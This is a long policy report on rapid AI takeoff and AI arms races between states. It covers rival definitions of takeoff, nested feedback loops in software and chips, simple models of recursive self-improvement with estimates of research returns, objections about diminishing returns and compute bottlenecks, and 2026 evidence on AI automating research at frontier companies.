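# Rapid AI Takeoff and an AI Arms Race: What Governments Must Prepare For

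## What do "rapid takeoff" and "AI arms race" mean?

In a rapid AI takeoff, AI systems take over AI research, and progress that would have taken years happens in months. In an AI arms race, states compete for the most capable AI as they once competed for battleships and missiles. Each speeds up because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. The two scenarios could occur together or separately.

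Neither a rapid takeoff nor an arms race is certain, but a government may still have good reason to plan for both, because it can plan from a scenario without a forecast. A forecast puts a probability on an event, while a scenario assumes the event happens so that planners can work out what they would wish they had prepared. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, or for another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on the odds. An event is worth preparing for if it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would find the state unready. A probability alone is also of limited use to officials, because they cannot tell from it whether any particular policy would change it.

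How much a government should spend on preparing for a rapid takeoff still depends partly on how likely one is, since preparing for one contingency takes money and attention from others. People who have studied rapid takeoff at least consider it plausible. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters. The participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now. Their agreement is modest evidence, since people who give a day and a half to a subject probably lean towards taking it seriously, but the claim they agreed on is also modest.

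### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, and the differences matter. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but human labour to be fully automated only by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues also report that in policy exercises in 2024, players' recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning time they thought they had.

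Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026, however, US government texts have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it requires chips, data centres and electricity. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), frontier companies, which build the most capable models, use compute to serve customers, to research how to make models stronger and to research how to make them safer. All three uses draw on the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others.

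### Rival definitions of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The classic account comes from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

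The argument requires the step to repeat, which Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a loop in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its predecessor at building the next. Ord calls any such loop recursive self-improvement, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon dwindle. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress keeps accelerating, is only one possible result. A company that announces that its last model helped build its new one has shown that the loop exists, but not that it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

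Good's version also starts late, with a machine that already surpasses every human. Current versions start earlier, with AI research automation, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI. These systems can do a small share of the work at first and take on more over time.

Good's argument includes no timescale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which measures the speed of takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For governments, the moderate category is too broad. A takeoff of several months leaves no time to pass an ordinary law or complete a budget cycle, while one of several years might leave enough, so it makes sense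 to call a takeoff rapid if it takes months or less.

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches "human level", but there may be no identifiable day when that happens, because a system can outdo specialists in one field while it struggles in another. Later writers have chosen other starting points. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. He conceded that 20 percent was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5 percent, while by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 to 100 percent would take three years, and that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than one more. His framework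 could therefore give a takeoff of three years or of some months, depending on which of these two periods is called "takeoff".

*Agreements Have a Clock* defines takeoff by milestones in AI research. Takeoff starts with an "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine learning engineering, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months at full speed, when a company uses half of its compute to build stronger models and 5 percent for safety. The paper takes the 18-month figure as an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not an independent estimate.

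In 2018, AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to define takeoff speed instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before its first one-year doubling starts. If the one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling has finished, the takeoff is fast.

"Slow" is a strange word for this. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* reasonably objects that "slow" here means smooth or continuous, and that a smooth takeoff might well end sooner than a jerky one.

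AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when gross world product doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many, which would fail Christiano's test for slowness. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Data for such remote periods are sparse, so these findings are tentative. On this evidence, though, the world economy has not had a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense for about five thousand years.

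Statisticians could apply Christiano's test, but only after output has already doubled, so it is useless as a warning.

### Fast in the laboratory, slow in the economy

Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. Suppose that in January a frontier company finishes a model that can do the work of its own research staff, and keeps it in-house. Thousands of copies run experiments day and night, and by September the company has a system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Customers that year have a somewhat better assistant, hospitals and factories work much as before, and world output grows by 3 percent. The takeoff took eight months on Bostrom's clock. Christiano's test does not yet show a takeoff, and the takeoff will count as slow if output doubles over the next four years and only afterwards doubles in a single year.

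Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. They warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the companies. Inventions also normally take time to affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

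The delay could be much shorter this time. Software spreads through the internet almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a capable enough system might help organisations to adopt it. But rebuilding a factory or a ministry around AI is much harder than signing up for a chatbot. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". A government that watches only growth and employment figures is tracking impact, and in the example above it would have learned of the capabilities takeoff after it was over.

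The phrase "nested takeoff" has no settled source. A working definition is a takeoff in which a fast feedback loop, where AI improves software, runs inside slower loops in chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The software loop could complete many cycles before the slower loops complete one.

### What makes a competition an arms race

Scholars of international relations use "arms race" more strictly than politicians do. For them, a build-up counts as an arms race only if it is military, each state is reacting to the other, and each speeds up out of fear of falling behind.

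*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation, in which states acquire similar equipment for their own reasons. The two are easy to confuse. For example, two neighbours might both buy drones because drones have become cheap and a distant war has shown their value. A graph of their spending would look like a race, even though each would have bought just as many if the other had bought none.

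The military test concerns the purpose of the build-up. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arms development promises to improve a state's military power relative to an adversary, and one side's gain in relative power is the other's loss. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports a stricter version from the analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that real arms races involve countable weapons and abnormal growth in military spending. He concludes that the AI competition shows neither.

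That version fits battleships better than it fits AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. A data centre used to answer customers' questions one week could be used to plan air operations the next, so a state might gain considerable military power that doesn't appear in its defence budget. Normal military spending is therefore weaker evidence against an arms race in AI than against one in missiles.

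Fear is the hardest of the three to establish. It usually grows out of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. States in this position can hold back or negotiate instead of racing. Speeches are poor evidence of their motives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how politicians, above all in the United States, use the image of a race to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", the stated way to beat China was to out-innovate it and spare developers European-style rules. A politician who talks this way may be afraid of China, or may want lighter regulation and find China a convenient reason. Costly decisions are better evidence, such as when a government raises its military budget soon after a rival's weapons test and gives the test as its reason.

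Commercial competition alone is not an arms race, because it isn't military and usually isn't driven by fear. Frontier AI companies compete for customers, staff and chips, often against other companies from the same country. A company that falls behind loses revenue, but a competitor's better product doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Commercial competition can still contribute to an arms race, because the companies build technology that armed forces may later want.

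A race to be first to one goal is different again, because it ends when someone reaches the goal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one party can win such a race. An arms race can go on for decades, and the state in second place may still have enough weapons to deter an attack. But second place in a race to superintelligence might be worth nothing if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. A state that expected a rival to gain this advantage might consider a preventive attack, one meant to stop the rival before it does.

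The remedies differ too. States in an arms race can agree to limit their weapons and count them. In a race to a single goal there is no stockpile to limit, so states would have to agree on how fast to approach the goal, or whether to approach it at all. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, usually once development crosses an agreed threshold. It depends on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

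## How could AI progress speed up, and how do the feedback loops nest?

Developers can make AI more powerful by improving its software or by running it on better or more chips. If AI systems did this work, each kind of improvement could speed up further improvement of the same kind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes these three feedback loops. One cycle takes months in software and years in chip production, so the loops could nest, with several software cycles running within a single chip production cycle.

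The usual measure of progress across all three is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If a new training method produces the same model with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled, though nobody has bought a chip. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a sense of how much feedback could matter. In his central scenario, going from 20 to 100 percent automation took about 12 years if humans did all the research, and about five if AI gradually took over some of the work. (His three-year best guess also allows for uncertainty about the inputs.)

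### Three loops at three speeds

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the methods that developers apply after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after the main training take much less time. The loop also needs compute for experiments, and a shortage of it may limit progress more than training time does.

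In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that TSMC uses. Existing factories then make better chips. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates the industry would need about a year to make as many chips as it has already made. New manufacturing machines take longer because someone has to build and install them. Hardware researchers must also test their ideas in the physical world, and they pass on much of their know-how through apprenticeship, leaving little written material for an AI to learn from.

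In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. A new chip factory takes years to build. The loop requires a huge range of physical skills, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because all of it happens on computers and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. A company in a hurry also gains most from automating the work that produces results soonest. Even if AI took over chip research on the same day, the software loop could complete three or four rounds of training before the new chips arrived in large numbers.

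The software loop would keep running after the slower loops started. Developers can design software to suit new chips and run larger experiments with more chips, so each round of an outer loop allows further software progress. The delays also limit how sudden a takeoff could be. Davidson and colleagues consider a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense (minutes to days) very unlikely, because compute is limited and new models take months to train.

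### If the software loop stalls

Handing research over to AI should speed up progress at first, but progress could slow again if each improvement makes the next one too hard, even with AI doing all the work. Davidson and colleagues think it about as likely as not that the software loop alone would keep progress accelerating. They give higher odds when the outer loops are also running.

| Loops in operation | Slowest step in the cycle | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
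|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model: about 3 months | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Software and chip technology | Making new chips: many months | About 75% | About 10^18 times |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories: years | About 90% | About 10^23 times |

These odds are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to interfere. The reasons the odds rise are easier to assess than the odds themselves. Each doubling of research on computing hardware has doubled the computing power a dollar buys about five times, a better return than most estimates for software. The argument for production is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in robot design would add to that growth.

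A slower and broader explosion could therefore still follow a failed software explosion. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and then slows. Chip technology and production later start a second acceleration, which is slow at first but eventually extremely fast. In their "gradual" scenario, the software loop is too weak to accelerate, and AI progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until the outer loops gather speed. A government would therefore be unwise to conclude that the danger had passed because AI progress slowed after a hectic year.

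The slower route would also involve more countries. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the compute. Better chips would require Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that depended on building factories would favour states that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

### A simple model of the software loop

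Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, model the software loop with the stock of chips held fixed. Let A be the level of software, in units such that doubling A helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI. Let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

A = R^r

where r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much new research as the one before.

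Once AI does all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to A. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

As an illustration, suppose that the first doubling takes three months.

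| Months per doubling (rounded) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| r = 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| r = 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 30 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times better. If r stayed at 2, any number of further doublings would fit into the following two months. Nobody expects this, and something outside the model would interrupt the acceleration long before then.

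Progress could still be fast if r is below 1, the case Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier company's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. With so much extra labour, the first doubling might take one month instead of three, and with r at 0.7 the software would then improve about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson say this is similar to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in early 2025, when they wrote, including the gains from new chips and higher spending. A state that froze its chip supply on the day AI became able to do AI research might still face another year of progress at that pace.

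### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when humans did the work, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch. The central estimate for image recognition, the field most like today's frontier AI, is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

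Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures, which measure efficiency and so largely miss new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. Accounting for each of these might double r, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But compute was growing throughout the period, and the extra chips may explain some of the software improvement. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 when chips are fixed. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming fixed hardware and no human intervention.

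Chan and colleagues report newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation.

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, which is evidence that the software loop could accelerate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Epoch's figure for image recognition uses the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort, and the correction for fixed chips is a judgement large enough to move r across that threshold.

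### How long does one turn of the loop take?

In reality, someone has to train the next system before better software can help research, but the model leaves out this delay. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time" and argues that most models of intelligence explosions have neglected it.

He compares the loop to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to matter much for a microphone, but in AI they could last months. In the illustration with r at 2, the fifth doubling takes about three weeks. A company that needs three months to train a model can't double that quickly unless each new model provides several doublings or most of the gains come without retraining.

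Ord examines how this affects the most extreme prediction, that growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simple model this happens whenever r is above 1. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, equal to 2 − 1/r in Eth and Davidson's terms, but the threshold is 1 in both.) Once progress comes in steps, such growth requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first step takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all the steps finish within two years. If the steps instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which AI becomes infinitely capable, however large the gain at each step.

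Eth and Davidson had already considered shrinking training times. If the first training run takes two months and each run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs can fit into eight months. To shorten runs this way, the company has to use part of its efficiency gains for speed instead of for stronger models. Ord accepts the arithmetic but expects generation times to reach a minimum. Growth would then pass through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens the loop, much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

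Under Ord's correction, growth could still be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a particular date, and he thinks an explosion would more likely take this form. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of AI progress every year, so whether growth could become infinite makes little practical difference to a ministry.

His points about measurement matter more for the estimates of r. A value of r measured over a limited period gives some evidence about what comes next, but it cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because that depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has reached yet. Models of this kind also mostly track efficiency, meaning how many copies of an equally clever AI can run on the same compute. Ord regards this as a lower bound in one respect, since developers could use the gains to make AI cleverer. But even unlimited effective compute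 might not produce skill in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies devoted far more people and money to them. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make regardless of who does the research.

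The model already includes this effect. With r at 2, each doubling of software takes about 40 percent more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce has doubled. Research productivity also fell steeply in the chip industry, where r was well above 1. Davidson estimates r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both figures may be too high because factories also learned from experience. Acceleration depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and falling research productivity alone doesn't determine that.

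Thorstad has a better argument about how long rapid growth can last. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A high value of r today could fall in the same way.

Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but they doubt this will happen just as AI reaches human level, because AI still learns very inefficiently. They roughly estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the time a person becomes a productive adult, while developers in early 2025 were using close to 10^26 to train the largest models. This gap suggests that much better methods are possible, but not that researchers would find them quickly.

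Thorstad also cites a survey of fields, from chess to weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in the odds of winning, and nobody has shown which kind of scale is right for intelligence.

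Thorstad rejects the claim that growth in machine intelligence will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A much shorter burst of progress than the one he argues against could overwhelm a government.

### Would experiments run out of compute?

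Software researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional data centres, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to use the chips.

How serious this is depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute could still limit it however many AI researchers there are. The data on research compute and wages are also patchy.

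Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why a fixed supply of chips might not stop the loop. More efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And AI systems doing the research could put far more thought into choosing experiments, catching errors before a run starts, and stopping it once the result is clear.

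They also give a reason to doubt their own replies. In the past, each new generation of chips let researchers try ideas at a new scale, where some discoveries were easy. With a fixed stock of chips, there would be no new scales to explore, so returns might diminish faster than the historical estimates of r suggest.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. To settle the question, we need to know how well small experiments predict the results of large ones as models grow, and the frontier companies are in the best position to find out.

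### Would a few stubborn tasks hold everything up?

Thorstad also points out that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up might be choosing what to study or doing physical work in a data centre.

Eth and Davidson reach a more hopeful conclusion from much the same arithmetic. Once AI can do 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the remaining 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before. A tenfold or twentyfold limit would rule out an endless explosion but still allow years of progress in a few months.

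The limit also moves if AI keeps learning new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. More efficient AI does more research with the same compute, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper's model treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Efficiency gains therefore help less and less unless AI also becomes able to do more of the tasks that still need humans.

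Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Claims that the last few percent of tasks will be automated quickly, or never, are therefore mostly guesses.

### A century of progress in a decade

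Rapid technical change might not need a software loop. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade just by adding to the world's supply of researchers.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the compute needed to run AI was falling tenfold and the compute available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. The 600-fold figure allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work.

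Their conservative scenario begins when AI matches the combined research effort of humanity. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by then, that there is no software feedback loop, and that other progress is slower than today. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, but the increase in their scenario is still about a thousand times larger.

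The margin depends heavily on the assumption, made even in the conservative scenario, that software efficiency improves 2.5-fold every year for ten years. The fishing problem applies to those improvements too. If efficiency stopped improving, the growing supply of chips alone would multiply research effort about a thousandfold, which would be enough to meet the 600-fold figure but not the higher figure that allows for experiments.

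"A century of progress" is also an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and particle physics might advance much less than mathematics or computer science, so a government could see a century's worth of new theorems long before it saw as much progress in medicine. They expect physical industry to accelerate later, once robots can build factories and more robots. That acceleration would probably start gradually, because humans would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

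## How likely is a rapid takeoff?

A rapid takeoff requires AI to take over nearly all AI research and progress to accelerate as a result. In 2026 the evidence that AI could soon take over the research became strong. The evidence about what would follow is weaker, and forecasters still disagree widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he still gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, which is higher than the chance of many disasters governments already prepare for.

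### How much AI research does AI already do?

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. If Anthropic's share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100 percent in November 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's fuller data and also arrived at late 2027. That date could be too early, because the remaining work is probably harder than the first 26 percent. The figures also come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic decides what counts as high-level supervision.

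The best-known outside measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. According to Anthropic, its models could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The Decoder reports that METR then found Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

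IFP, a Washington think tank, says the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. But going from an hour and a half to 12 hours in a year means doubling every four months, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. From 12 hours in spring 2026, models would reach a month of full-time work by mid-2027 if the length doubles every four months, and by mid-2028 if it doubles every seven.

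A model that fails half the time still needs a supervisor. The time horizon at 80 percent reliability reached only three hours in April 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Toner and colleagues think a high degree of automation will probably require AI to reliably complete tasks that take several months. They add that tests mostly leave out "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and no clear measure of success.

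Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so a model gained nothing from being better at coding. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. IFP describes a similar result from Anthropic, whose models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent. Two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent.

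Eight tasks and two researchers are small samples, and choosing the next experiment is easier than deciding what a company should study next year. But if the results hold more widely, a chip shortage would limit research less than many people expect, because well-chosen experiments need fewer chips.

It has become hard to measure how much AI helps human researchers. METR (2026) ran a trial in which each developer did some tasks with AI and others without it, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. A separate METR note (2026) starts from the claim that Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic model implies that research output rose about 2.8-fold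 (8^0.5).

METR has also used a simple model to forecast that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, according to IFP. The model extends recent trends, so 2032 is probably too late if time horizons keep doubling every four months. That date could be too early if messy tasks prove much harder than tidy ones.

### Has AI progress sped up?

AI could do far more of the research without speeding up progress. It might be doing the less important work, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas might offset the labour it adds. IFP's review of the evidence found that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

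AI progress had already sped up once before the dispute in August, which was about whether a second speed-up had begun. Epoch AI looked at data from 2023 onwards and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI did little AI research when these models first appeared, so the first speed-up isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

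METR published newer evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

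METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the estimate may have fallen in that case because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

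Unreleased models may explain part of the conflict with Epoch. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. One unusually large training run could produce such a jump. But Anthropic's internal models show progress continuing at the faster rate, which doesn't fit a single jump. If this is right, officials who follow only public benchmarks will learn of an acceleration late.

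In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's public statements are a poor substitute. In its public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

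Anthropic has probably sped up, though perhaps by much less than a factor of two. No comparable assessment exists for the other frontier companies, but the figure for all developers is lower, so they may not have sped up as much.

### Is AI causing the speed-up?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, so other researchers have tried to judge from public information whether it is plausible.

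Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better software requires researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

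Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The two figures agree surprisingly well, but people judge their own productivity badly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

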